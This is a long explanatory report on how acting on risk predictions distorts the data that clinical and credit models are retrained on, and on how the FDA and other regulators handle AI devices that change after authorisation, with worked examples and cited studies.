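Retraining makes this measurement problem dangerous for patients. In the first hospital's new records, patients like the 100 have a 30% risk of deteriorating, so a model fitted to those records will predict 30% for them. If the hospital's threshold for an alert is 40%, the new version won't flag any of them. Staff then no longer give them early treatment, and 60 out of 100 deteriorate.

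### The intensive-care simulation

Akhil Vaid and colleagues estimated how much damage this can do, in a simulation published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2023. They used 130,000 critical care admissions at two hospital systems, Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, according to Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* The models predicted death or acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, in the first five days after admission to intensive care. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the losses in three scenarios:

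| What the simulated hospital does | Loss |
|---|---|
| Uses a mortality model, then retrains it once | The model loses 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| Uses a kidney-injury model, then builds a mortality model | The mortality model loses 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| Runs both models at the same time | Each cuts the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

If a mortality model started with a specificity of 90%, the drop in the first row would lower it to between 55% and 82%. The model would then wrongly flag 18% to 45% of survivors, up from 10%.

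The second scenario is the hardest for a hospital to notice. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some of the deaths that would have followed it. A team that later builds a mortality model from those records will underestimate how dangerous the early signs of kidney failure are, and may not know that a kidney alarm was running. In the third scenario, staff act on one model's predictions, which makes the other model's predictions out of date even though neither model is retrained.

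The patients in this study were real, but the models' effects on their care were simulated, so the losses depend on the researchers' assumptions about those effects. The ranges are wide, and they show that the damage can be large but not how large it would be at any particular hospital. Vaid and colleagues therefore recommend that developers simulate their own updating strategy at each site before using it. Girish Nadkarni, one of the senior authors, said the lesson was that predictive models need regular maintenance, not that they are unreliable. That is fair if maintenance means more than frequent retraining, which caused the loss in the first scenario.

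### When retraining settles down

In the example of the 100 patients, the second version predicts 30%, so the alerts stop and staff no longer treat these patients early. The records then contain 60 deteriorations again, so the third version predicts 60% and the alerts resume. The predictions alternate between 60% and 30% for as long as the hospital keeps retraining.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when this kind of cycle stops. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. One of their examples is a bank that charges a higher interest rate to a borrower it considers risky, which makes the borrower more likely to default. In their notation, θ stands for a model's parameters, D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results from using that model, and ℓ for the loss, or size of the prediction error. They define two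 kinds of model:

Stable: θ_S = argmin over θ of the average ℓ(Z; θ), for cases Z drawn from D(θ_S)

Optimal: θ_O = argmin over θ of the average ℓ(Z; θ), for cases Z drawn from D(θ)

Retraining a stable model on the cases produced by its own use gives the same model back. An optimal model has the lowest error when each candidate is judged on the cases its own use would produce.

Retraining always converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β, where ε measures how far the distribution of cases can shift for a given change in the model's parameters, γ is the loss's minimum curvature, and β limits how fast the loss's slope can change. If ε is larger than γ/β, or if the loss has no positive γ or no finite β, retraining can fail to converge.

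Suppose the hospital drops its 40% threshold and treats a share of the high-risk patients equal to their predicted risk. Untreated patients have a 60% risk and treated patients 30%, so a prediction of p leads to an actual rate of 0.6 − 0.3p. With squared error as the loss, γ/β is 1 and ε is 0.3, so the condition holds. Successive versions of the model predict 60%, 42%, 47% and 46%, then stay at 46%. With the fixed threshold, the condition fails because a tiny change in a prediction near 40% can change the actual risk by 30 points.

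A stable model isn't necessarily good for patients. With the first version, the hospital treated 60% of the group, and 42 of the 100 patients deteriorated. With the stable version, it treats only 46%, and 46 patients deteriorate, even though the predictions now match the results. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, give a similar example of a patient whose risk is 50% untreated and 10% treated. A stable score might be about 30%, which would prompt a milder treatment than the patient needs.

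A stable model also isn't always the most accurate. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. With one choice of numbers, the stable model predicts a 75% chance of heads and is exactly right. The optimal model predicts 83%, and the coin lands heads 77% of the time. Overstating the chance of heads lowers the average error because it pushes the coin toward heads, which makes the result easier to predict. The stable and optimal models are close if predictions have a weak effect and the loss function curves enough, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stress in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable model can be far from optimal.

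Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) proved in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one reaches a stable model in a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest round alone. This can make it easier for a hospital to reach a stable model, but that model may still undertreat people.

### Accurate models that harm patients

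The alarm helped patients while its accuracy appeared to fall, but a model can also harm patients while appearing accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example. A cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage disease wants to reduce overtreatment. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, then treats only the patients with the better outlook, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now withholds it from the patients it would help most.

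For example, of 100 patients with slow tumours, 60 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of 100 with fast tumours, 40 survive six months with radiotherapy and 20 without it. When everyone is treated, the model has an AUROC of 0.60. Under the new policy, patients with fast tumours go untreated and 20 more of them die within six months. The AUROC rises to 0.71 because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart. Someone monitoring only the AUROC would conclude that the model had improved.

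The same paper works out what a change in AUROC means in a simplified setting. The model uses one yes-or-no feature, the mix of patients stays the same, and doctors previously treated either everybody or nobody:

| Who gets treatment under the new policy | Earlier practice | AUROC rises | AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good outlook | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
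| Patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The cancer centre is in the first row. The alarm that prevented 30 deteriorations is in the last, where a falling AUROC is a sign of benefit. Real hospitals rarely fit any row exactly, because doctors were usually treating some patients already, and van Amsterdam and colleagues don't recommend the table for evaluating new models. The table is useful because it shows that a rise or fall in AUROC can't be interpreted without knowing who was being treated before the model was introduced.

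Checking calibration doesn't solve this problem. The paper also proves that if a model is perfectly calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then either it changed nobody's treatment or the changes had no effect on the outcome. In this setting, a hospital that requires calibration to stay the same is therefore requiring a useless model. Outside this setting, drift could happen to offset the effect of treatment, so good calibration doesn't prove that a real model is useless.

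The authors suggest that their result helps explain findings like the low AUROC of Epic's first sepsis alarm at Michigan, since a helpful alarm can make prediction harder. That is possible in principle, but the score was low partly because of how Epic had defined sepsis, so it does not by itself show that the alarm helped patients.

Retraining can make a harmful prediction look more and more certain. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance, so these patients don't get it and die. When the hospital retrains the model on those deaths, the predicted survival falls to 0%. ECMO may have since improved enough to save some of these patients, but the hospital no longer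 collects the evidence that would show it. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* adds that learning suffers even when the prediction is right, because a death after doctors withdraw treatment can't confirm that the patient would have died anyway.

### Applicants who never got a loan

A lender uses a model to approve 600 of 1,000 loan applicants, and 60 of the 600 default, or 10%. The 400 rejected applicants might have defaulted at a rate of 40%, in which case the model correctly identified them as a riskier group. Or they might also have defaulted at 10%, in which case the lender turned away 360 people who would have repaid, without lowering its default rate. The lender's records are the same in both cases. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which cases get an outcome label.

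The share of cases with missing outcomes can be very large. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses public data from LendingClub, an online lender, with 53,367 loans issued in 2012 and 337,277 applications rejected. Borrowers defaulted on 8,644 of the loans, or 16%. If LendingClub had approved everyone, the overall default rate could have been anywhere from 2% to 89%, depending on how many rejected applicants would have defaulted. Ruling out these absurd extremes takes assumptions rather than data. Loan amounts are also hard to compare, because the amount recorded for a rejected application is what the person requested, while the amount for an issued loan may be a smaller sum set by the credit department.

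The gap in the records can also hide unfairness. Here are the 1,000 applicants again, split into two groups, supposing that the rejected applicants would have repaid just as reliably as the approved ones:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Approved | 400 | 200 |
| Approved borrowers who default | 40 (10%) | 20 (10%) |
| Rejected applicants who would have repaid | 90 | 270 |
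| Share of all reliable applicants who were rejected | 20% | 60% |

The lender can see only the first three rows. It can defend the gap in approvals by saying that the rejected members of group B were riskier, and the equal default rates among its borrowers seem to support the claim that it treats both groups alike. The last two rows would refute that defence, but a fairness measure based on repayment can use only the outcomes of accepted applicants, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes. A bank's back-test is also limited to the outcomes of accepted applicants.

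*The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) argues that lenders should, at a minimum, measure fairness among the people the model is used on, which here means all applicants. Most ways of doing so involve guessing the missing outcomes of rejected applicants. The accuracy of the guesses depends on why the outcomes are missing. If the lender decided only on recorded information, approved borrowers with similar records can stand in for the rejected applicants, if such borrowers exist. If a loan officer rejected people because of something that isn't in the data, such as a court judgment, approved borrowers with the same recorded details are probably safer than the rejected applicants.

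### Holding some patients out

The most direct remedy is a holdout, a randomly chosen set of patients whose scores staff never see. Doctors treat these patients as they would without the model, so the patients' outcomes reflect the risk the model is meant to predict. The hospital can then use their data to test and retrain the model.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues develop the idea using a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Doctors prescribe aspirin to women with high scores, and the aspirin lowers their risk. A new score fitted to all women's records would therefore underestimate the danger for women like them. With a holdout, some women get the best care available without a score, and the next version is fitted only to their records. The paper compares this with leaving the old score in place and with retraining on everyone. Under its assumptions,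 which include steady drift and a cost that depends on the score's accuracy, the total cost of a well-chosen holdout grows in proportion to N^(2/3), where N is the number of patients, so eight times as many patients would mean about four times the cost. Under either alternative the error persists, so the cost would be eight times as high.

However, some patients in the holdout will deteriorate because they were not treated. In the example of the 1,000 patients, measuring the 60% risk among flagged patients to within 10 percentage points requires about 92 flagged patients, and therefore a holdout of about 920. Treatment would have prevented roughly 28 deteriorations in that holdout. Measuring the risk as precisely for a group that makes up 8% of patients would require a random holdout of about 11,500, in which treatment would have prevented about 345 deteriorations. An ethics committee is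 unlikely to accept that much harm to audit one subgroup.

A holdout is especially useful for a model that changes often. Since no version's scores affected the held-out patients' care, the hospital can run every later version on the same records and compare the results fairly, at least until the patients or ordinary care change. The hospital can also check whether the alarm helps by comparing the share of held-out patients who deteriorate (8%) with the share of everyone else who does (5%), but that result applies only to the versions staff were using at the time.

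### The objection to withholding an alarm

A doctor who has a useful warning about a patient normally has a duty to consider it. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, accept that a holdout conflicts with this duty, and that patients in the holdout would reasonably expect a score if they knew one was available. Asking for consent doesn't fully solve the problem, because volunteers differ from other patients, and a model trained on them may be wrong for everybody else. Consent also doesn't excuse exposing someone to serious harm.

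Proponents of a holdout reply that the alternatives also harm people. If the hospital never updates the model, its accuracy decays, and if it retrains on everyone, the model may come to underestimate the risk of the patients who most need help. A holdout limits the harm to a smaller number of people. If the hospital randomly selects whole wards or clinics instead of individuals, doctors don't have to treat patients on the same ward differently, but some places then get worse care than others.

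Chislett and colleagues think whether a holdout is ethical depends on the model. They think a case can be made for one with SPARRA, a Scottish score that estimates the risk of an emergency hospital admission within a year, because family doctors consider many things besides the score and any harm from withholding it would probably be small and slow. For Epic's sepsis alarm, they say a holdout would be "a gross violation of widely accepted clinical research ethics," because the patients are already in hospital and a missed case can be fatal.

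This verdict assumes that the alarm helps, as the paper does from the outset for prediction models in general. Nobody has established that Epic's alarm does. When doctors don't know whether an alarm helps, withholding it from some patients is an ordinary trial, and the Saudi sepsis trial hid its alerts from whole wards for months on that basis. The objection to withholding an alarm becomes much stronger once a trial has found a benefit, which is unfortunately also when acting on the alarm distorts the records most.

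Chislett and colleagues wrote in 2024 that holdouts were not yet standard, and newer work on the problem is still mostly methods, simulations and proposals. A recent exception in live care is Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues' *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (2026). The researchers randomly assigned 10,422 visits to a heart ward, in clusters, to usual care or a screen showing patients' changing risk. They compared the hours patients spent free of events such as death or an emergency transfer to intensive care, so preventing a predicted event did not count against the display. The usual-care patients were in effect a holdout, though the trial was designed to test the display rather than to retrain the model behind it.

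### Approving a few applicants at random

The lender can create a holdout by approving a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject. If it turns down 400 applicants a month and lends to 5% of them anyway, it makes 240 such loans in a year. If 24 of those borrowers default, the lender can estimate the default rate among rejected applicants at 10%, give or take about 4 points, which is good evidence that its model is rejecting reliable customers. If the true rate is 40%, about 96 borrowers will default on debts they couldn't afford. The last results arrive two years after the experiment begins.

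*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses a rare kind of data, real loans that a microlender had approved at random. It shows that testing a model only on previously accepted customers gives misleading results that tend to overstate how well the model will do on all applicants. Guessing the outcomes of rejected applicants and adding them to the training data helped only modestly. Using similar guesses to evaluate the model was more promising, and the researchers estimated that setting acceptance rates this way would raise profit by about 8%. They could not have checked either method reliably without the randomly approved loans.

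A lender can reduce the cost of exploratory approvals by choosing the applicants it is least sure about instead of picking at random. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) simulates a lender that sets aside 2%, 5% or 10% of each quarter for such approvals. Borderline applicants are cheaper to lend to than those very likely to default, but they aren't a representative sample of everyone rejected. The researchers could measure fairness against the true repayment of all 20,000 applicants because they generated the repayment data themselves. A real lender would still have to guess whether the applicants it never approved would have repaid.

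### Recording who was treated, and correcting for it

Hospitals that can't withhold an alarm can at least record how staff responded to it. Vaid called for health systems to track every patient whose care a prediction affected. Checking the model only on flagged patients for whom staff did not intervene doesn't work, because doctors have reasons for not intervening.

Return to the 100 flagged patients with a 60% risk. Suppose 60 have a high level of lactate, a sign of poor circulation, and 40 have a normal level. Doctors treat most of them but leave 25 untreated:

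| | Flagged | Untreated | Untreated who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High lactate | 60 | 5 | 4 (80%) |
| Normal lactate | 40 | 20 | 6 (30%) |
| Total | 100 | 25 | 10 (40%) |

The risk among untreated patients is 40%, which is too low an estimate for the whole group because doctors mostly left healthier patients untreated. A causal estimate corrects for this by applying the untreated rate in each row to everyone in that row. This gives 80% of 60 plus 30% of 40, or 60 of the 100 patients, which is the correct number.

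The correction depends on three assumptions. First, the untreated patients in each row must be as sick as the treated ones. If doctors left the five untreated patients in the sickest row alone because they looked well, the true risk for that row is higher than 80%. Second, every row must include some untreated patients, and the estimate for the sickest row is based on only those five. Third, the hospital must know which patients were treated because of the alarm. Chislett and colleagues doubt that this is usually possible, since doctors can seldom say how much a score influenced a decision. They think holdouts may be the only workable method until records improve.

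Researchers have adapted this kind of correction to monitoring. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) uses the example of the TREWS alarm, which estimates a patient's risk of septic shock under standard care alone. Ordinary monitoring would compare that estimate with outcomes after extra treatment, which is a different quantity. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023), which uses a model of hospital readmissions, adds that the assumptions a hospital has to defend depend on whether it uses ordinary records or data from an experiment. For cases where a decision prevents the outcome from being observed at all, D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recommends methods that Ben-Michael and colleagues developed and demonstrated in a criminal justice setting.

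A hospital can also use its existing records to imitate a trial, a method that *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* calls target trial emulation. Researchers first write down the trial they would have liked to run, including who is eligible, what staff do after an alert and when follow-up starts. They then reproduce it as closely as the records allow. This prevents some common mistakes, such as starting follow-up at different times for treated and untreated patients, but it can't supply patient information that nobody recorded. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends randomisation where it's feasible and methods like this where it isn't.

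Frequent retraining makes the correction harder. Each new version flags a somewhat different set of patients, and doctors may trust it more or less than the last one, so the hospital has to work out again who went untreated and why. If the model gets better and doctors start acting on nearly every alert, the hospital will have almost no untreated flagged patients to learn from.

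## US medical device rules for AI that changes after authorisation

If a clinical model is a medical device, retraining it may require a new application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), because the FDA authorises the version it has reviewed and makers normally have to apply again for significant changes. Since 2022, federal law has let the FDA authorise some future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). These plans make it practical to keep updating a model after it goes on sale, but the evidence for each update can come entirely from the maker's own tests on old cases. Public evidence on how AI devices perform in real use is much weaker, and the FDA has spent the past two years asking how to improve it.

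### How the FDA authorises a device

The FDA regulates software only if it meets the legal definition of a device. Congress has excluded some hospital software, including certain tools that give a doctor recommendations and let the doctor check the reasons behind them. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) puts the number of authorised AI devices at about 1,450, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology. A device can reach the market by three main routes:

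| Route | Typical device | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) notification | Moderate risk | The device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale |
| De Novo request | Low or moderate risk, and new in kind | The device is safe and effective in its own right |
| Premarket approval | High risk | Clinical evidence supports approval |

The American Hospital Association estimates that more than 96% of AI devices came through the 510(k) route, according to 24x7, a trade magazine. This route allows new software for reading scans to reach the market by matching an older product, which may itself have matched an even older one, without anyone having tested whether patients do better.

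Whichever route the maker takes, the FDA judges the device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. This works for a locked model, because the test results describe the version hospitals buy. If a model retrains every month, hospitals will be using it within weeks of launch in a version that no FDA reviewer has seen. The maker could apply again before each significant change, but that might mean twelve applications a year.

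### What a change control plan contains

The FDA proposed PCCPs in 2019 and authorised the first ones in 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress gave the plans a legal basis in 2022. The agency issued final guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024 and a new version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. PCCPs are optional, and the guidance is not binding.

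In a webinar on the 2024 version, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), agency staff went through the three parts of a plan.

The *description of modifications* lists each change the maker intends to make. There should be few changes, each specific enough to test, and they must keep the device within its intended use. FDA staff named three kinds of change that generally suit a plan: improving accuracy by retraining on new data from the same population, accepting data from new sources such as another scanner, and extending the device's use to a subgroup after retraining on more data from that subgroup. A maker could therefore use a PCCP to fix a subgroup gap that it lacked the data to fix at launch.

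The *modification protocol* describes how the maker will carry out and test each change. It covers how the maker will collect and separate its data, retrain the model, and deliver the update to users. It also includes the criteria the new version must meet, which the maker has to set before seeing the test results.

The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. It compares each modified version with the original rather than the most recent version, which gives some protection against performance declining gradually over many updates.

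The maker can later release an update without a new application if the description lists the change and the maker has followed the protocol's methods and met its performance criteria. The maker keeps a record of the change and its analysis. If either condition is not met, the maker has to check the ordinary rules, which will usually require a new application.

The FDA gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers in real time and is used with an imaging drug. Its plan allows retraining to make detection faster, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay above set levels. The maker retrains the model, makes it 20% faster with equivalent accuracy, and can release it. The maker then wants a version that works with a different dose of the drug. This change isn't in the plan and could significantly affect safety, so it needs a new application.

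The FDA doesn't review the test results before an update goes out under a plan. The maker should describe the update and the device's current performance in the labelling, so a hospital can at least find out that the model has changed. A company seeking 510(k) clearance by comparison with a device that has a plan must use the version the FDA reviewed, not a later update, which limits how far unreviewed updates can influence other products.

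### An update to a lung-scan reader

Fibresolve has been through this process. It reads chest CT scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The FDA authorised it in 2024 through the De Novo route, with a PCCP. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) tested an update. The study's authors include staff of IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve. Version 1 uses only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, a measure of how much air they can breathe out. If these details are missing, the software uses version 1.

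The researchers ran both versions on the 300 patients from the original study:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with IPF correctly identified | 34 of 83 (41%) | 37 of 83 (45%) |
| Other patients correctly identified | 188 of 217 (87%) | 191 of 217 (88%) |

The versions disagreed about only ten patients, and version 2 was right about eight of them.

Version 2 had to show a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%, the same standards as the original device. It also had to be "non-inferior" to version 1, meaning the data had to rule out a loss of more than 10 percentage points. Measured sensitivity rose by 3.6 points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 9.1), so the update passed easily.

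This test puts the burden of proof on the maker, but the margin is generous. A drop of 10 points from 41% would mean missing about eight more of the 83 patients with IPF, nearly a quarter of those version 1 identified.

Reusing the same patients makes the comparison more precise, but the registries and trials collected their cases between 2005 and 2018. The study is therefore good evidence that version 2 is no worse than version 1 on those patients, and much weaker evidence about patients and scanners in 2026. The study also provides little evidence about performance by race. About 43 of the 300 patients were not white, and if IPF was as common among them as among the rest, only about 12 had it. The margin of error on sensitivity for a group that size is nearly 30 percentage points. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe their subgroup analyses as exploratory and make no claims about specific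 groups.

### Automatic updates and versions for one site

A PCCP can include changes that software makes automatically. In the webinar, FDA staff confirmed that the guidance covers "continuously learning or adaptive AI." They said automatic changes add complexity, urged makers to discuss such plans with the agency before applying, and suggested setting limits on how far automatic updates can go. The maker should state how often it expects to update the device, from occasional updates of a mostly locked model to continuous ones, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024).

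It is unclear whether the FDA has ever authorised a device that learns continually. The staff who answered the webinar question didn't name one. Few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) of any kind. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (17%) had one.

The requirements are hard to meet for software that learns from each new case. A plan calls for specific changes and a test with a fixed pass mark. To comply automatically, the software would have to hold back each update, test it on patients whose diagnoses are known, and discard it if it failed. That is possible, but it amounts to very frequent scheduled retraining with an automated check. The test patients would also need to be replaced from time to time, or the device would keep passing a test on people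 who no longer resemble the patients it is used on.

According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the August 2025 guidance also recommends that the plan specify whether a change applies everywhere or only at certain sites. Adapting a model to one hospital can make it more accurate there, as with Epic's second sepsis alarm, but it leaves fewer cases for testing. Suppose the maker of a device like Fibresolve adapts it to a hospital with only 20 confirmed IPF cases for the test. If the local and original versions disagree as rarely as Fibresolve's two versions did, a local version exactly as good as the original will meet the 10-point margin only a little more than half the time. With 83 cases, it would almost always pass. The maker could pool results from many hospitals, but this would test the method of adapting the model rather than the version at any one hospital.

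### Three devices tested on patient outcomes

The PCCP tests a new version against an old one, so it matters how good the evidence for the old one was. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025:

| | Devices | Share of all devices |
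|---|---|---|
| Authorised | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Trial results posted on the public register | 12 | 0.9% |
| Results in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluated for patient outcomes | 3 | 0.2% |

Most of the 34 trials measured diagnostic accuracy rather than patient outcomes such as death, serious illness, quality of life or readmission to hospital. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34, and only three of the trials reported results by race or ethnicity.

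The count of three is probably too low. The researchers found trials through links in the FDA's device summaries and publications through automated searches, so they would have missed a trial that a summary didn't mention or a paper that used a different product name. Even so, the true number would have to be many times higher for outcome trials to be common. Not every device needs a trial that measures survival. More than three quarters are for radiology, and a good accuracy study may be enough for software that measures an organ on a scan.

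The public summaries contain little information about the patients in the original tests. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found no demographic information for 660 of 691 devices. Reporting looks better for 2024, when 46% of 168 summaries gave patients' sex, race or ethnicity, but only 15% gave race or ethnicity. A hospital that wants to know whether a device's accuracy for Black patients has fallen will usually have no starting figure to compare with.

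### What recalls can show

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) studied 950 devices authorised through November 2024. Sixty of them had a total of 182 recalls, about 43% of which came within a year of authorisation, according to AHA's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement.

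Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 devices and found that makers had recalled 43. Devices with a clinical study behind them did better:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Much of the gap between 2.6% and 7.8% may reflect other differences between the devices. After adjusting for those, Ren and colleagues estimated that devices with no information had 1.39 times the recall risk of those with a study. The plausible range ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data fit anything from a slightly lower risk to a much higher one. Whether the software came with hardware mattered more. Makers recalled 12% of combined products but only 2% of standalone software, though a recall of a combined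 product may be unrelated to its model.

Recalls are also poor evidence about drift. Half of those in Ren's study came within about 15 months of authorisation, which suggests that many of the faults were there from the start. A device whose performance declines slowly may never be recalled, because someone has to notice the decline first.

### Why incident reports miss drift

The FDA finds problems mainly through MAUDE, a database of adverse events. Manufacturers have to report any death or serious injury that a device may have caused, and any malfunction that would probably cause one if it happened again. Hospitals and importers also have reporting duties.

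Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, looked for reports on 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023 and found 943. Nearly two thirds concerned just two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor. The makers of those products may be more careful about reporting, so the counts don't show that the products are worse than others. Of the 943 reports, 857 were of malfunctions and two were of deaths. Both death reports indicated that the device was not to blame.

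Many reports lack basic facts. None gave the location of the event, 73% didn't show whether the person reporting was a health professional, and 32% had no date. Reports on other devices have fewer gaps.

Complete forms wouldn't solve the problem, because drift is a change in a rate and each report describes one event. Suppose a device reads scans from 1,000 patients with cancer a year, and the share of cancers it misses rises from 10% to 15%. It now misses 50 more cancers a year, but each one looks like the 100 expected misses. The software is running as designed, so a doctor has no obvious malfunction to report. Even if someone reported every miss, the FDA couldn't calculate the rate without knowing how many scans the device had read. A gap between subgroups is even harder to find, because the FDA would need the number of misses and the number of scans for each group. Babic and colleagues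 conclude that neither drift nor a subgroup gap fits the usual categories for reporting a malfunction.

The UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, has a similar approach to development to the FDA's. *From Bench to Bedside* notes that the two agencies and Health Canada issued joint principles on good machine learning practice in 2021. The three also published joint principles on predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) in 2023. But Great Britain requires more of makers than the US does in monitoring devices after release. Since June 2025, its regulations have required makers to plan how they will collect and assess data on their devices in use, rather than just report serious incidents. This makes makers more likely to have the data to detect drift. The regulations apply to devices in general, though, and don't limit how much accuracy an AI model can lose.

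### The 2025 request for comment

In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure AI devices in real use. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledged that makers mostly evaluate their devices on past data or fixed benchmarks, which "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments." The agency asked which measures and data sources people use, what result should trigger a closer look, and how they respond when performance falls. It especially wanted to hear about methods already in use at scale.

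MedTech Dive, a trade news site, reported more than 100 responses. Patients wanted stronger reporting after devices go on sale, and medical groups said manufacturers should be responsible for it. Device companies wanted the FDA to rely on existing rules. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that industry groups pointed to the quality-system regulation that already covers them.

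The American Hospital Association told the FDA that existing device frameworks don't fully account for bias, drift and false output from generative models. According to 24x7, it also suggested that the FDA could streamline clearance for makers that submit detailed monitoring plans.

The industry's position is harder to defend for models than for factories. A quality system can ensure that a maker investigates complaints and documents its changes, but evidence from MAUDE suggests that a drifting model produces few complaints. Congress seems to have had similar doubts, and it told the FDA to report, within 90 days of its 2026 funding becoming law, on whether it needs new legal powers to oversee AI devices after deployment.

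### Less evidence before sale, more after

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content). Whether the agency has already authorised such a device depends on the definition. The Congressional Research Service wrote in June that it apparently had not, and MedTech Dive later reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. But Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes UpDoc, a product the FDA cleared in December 2025, in which a language model talks to the patient and a fixed protocol underlies the conversation.

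No test can cover every case for a chatbot, because people can ask it anything. The FDA's paper compares this problem to licensing a doctor. A device would first undergo standard tests of knowledge and safety, and then clinical checks that, depending on its risk, range from checks against old records to a prospective study. The risk depends on how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do.

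The most important proposal the FDA is considering is to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the maker monitors it more closely in use. Monitoring could include repeating the original tests, having independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and checking for drift. In *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, its page on the paper, the FDA stresses that the paper isn't policy and doesn't address whether the agency has the legal power to do any of this.

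Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices authorised, proposed this exchange to the FDA in 2024. It argues that a study before launch tests one version on one group of patients, and that a small company may run out of money before finishing it. Monitoring continues for as long as the device is on sale and can catch failures that nobody predicted. The argument is strongest for models that change often. Many makers will build their devices on a language model that another company may update on its own schedule. After an update, a careful study of the old version loses much of its value.

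The main objection is that patients bear the risk while evidence is being collected. Suppose a chatbot fails to send a patient to emergency care in one of every 1,000 conversations, and clinicians review 200 random conversations a month. They would need to review about 3,000, which takes 15 months, to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure. If the chatbot handles 20,000 conversations a month, it will have failed about 300 patients in this way by then. If the underlying model changes every quarter, the clinicians review only 600 conversations per version and have a 45% chance of seeing a failure before that version is replaced.

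Reviewing only conversations that mention symptoms like chest pain would find the failures sooner. But a maker could also simulate thousands of emergencies before launch, without endangering anyone. Replacing some testing before launch with monitoring afterwards therefore makes more sense for common, mild errors, which monitoring finds quickly, than for rare, deadly ones.

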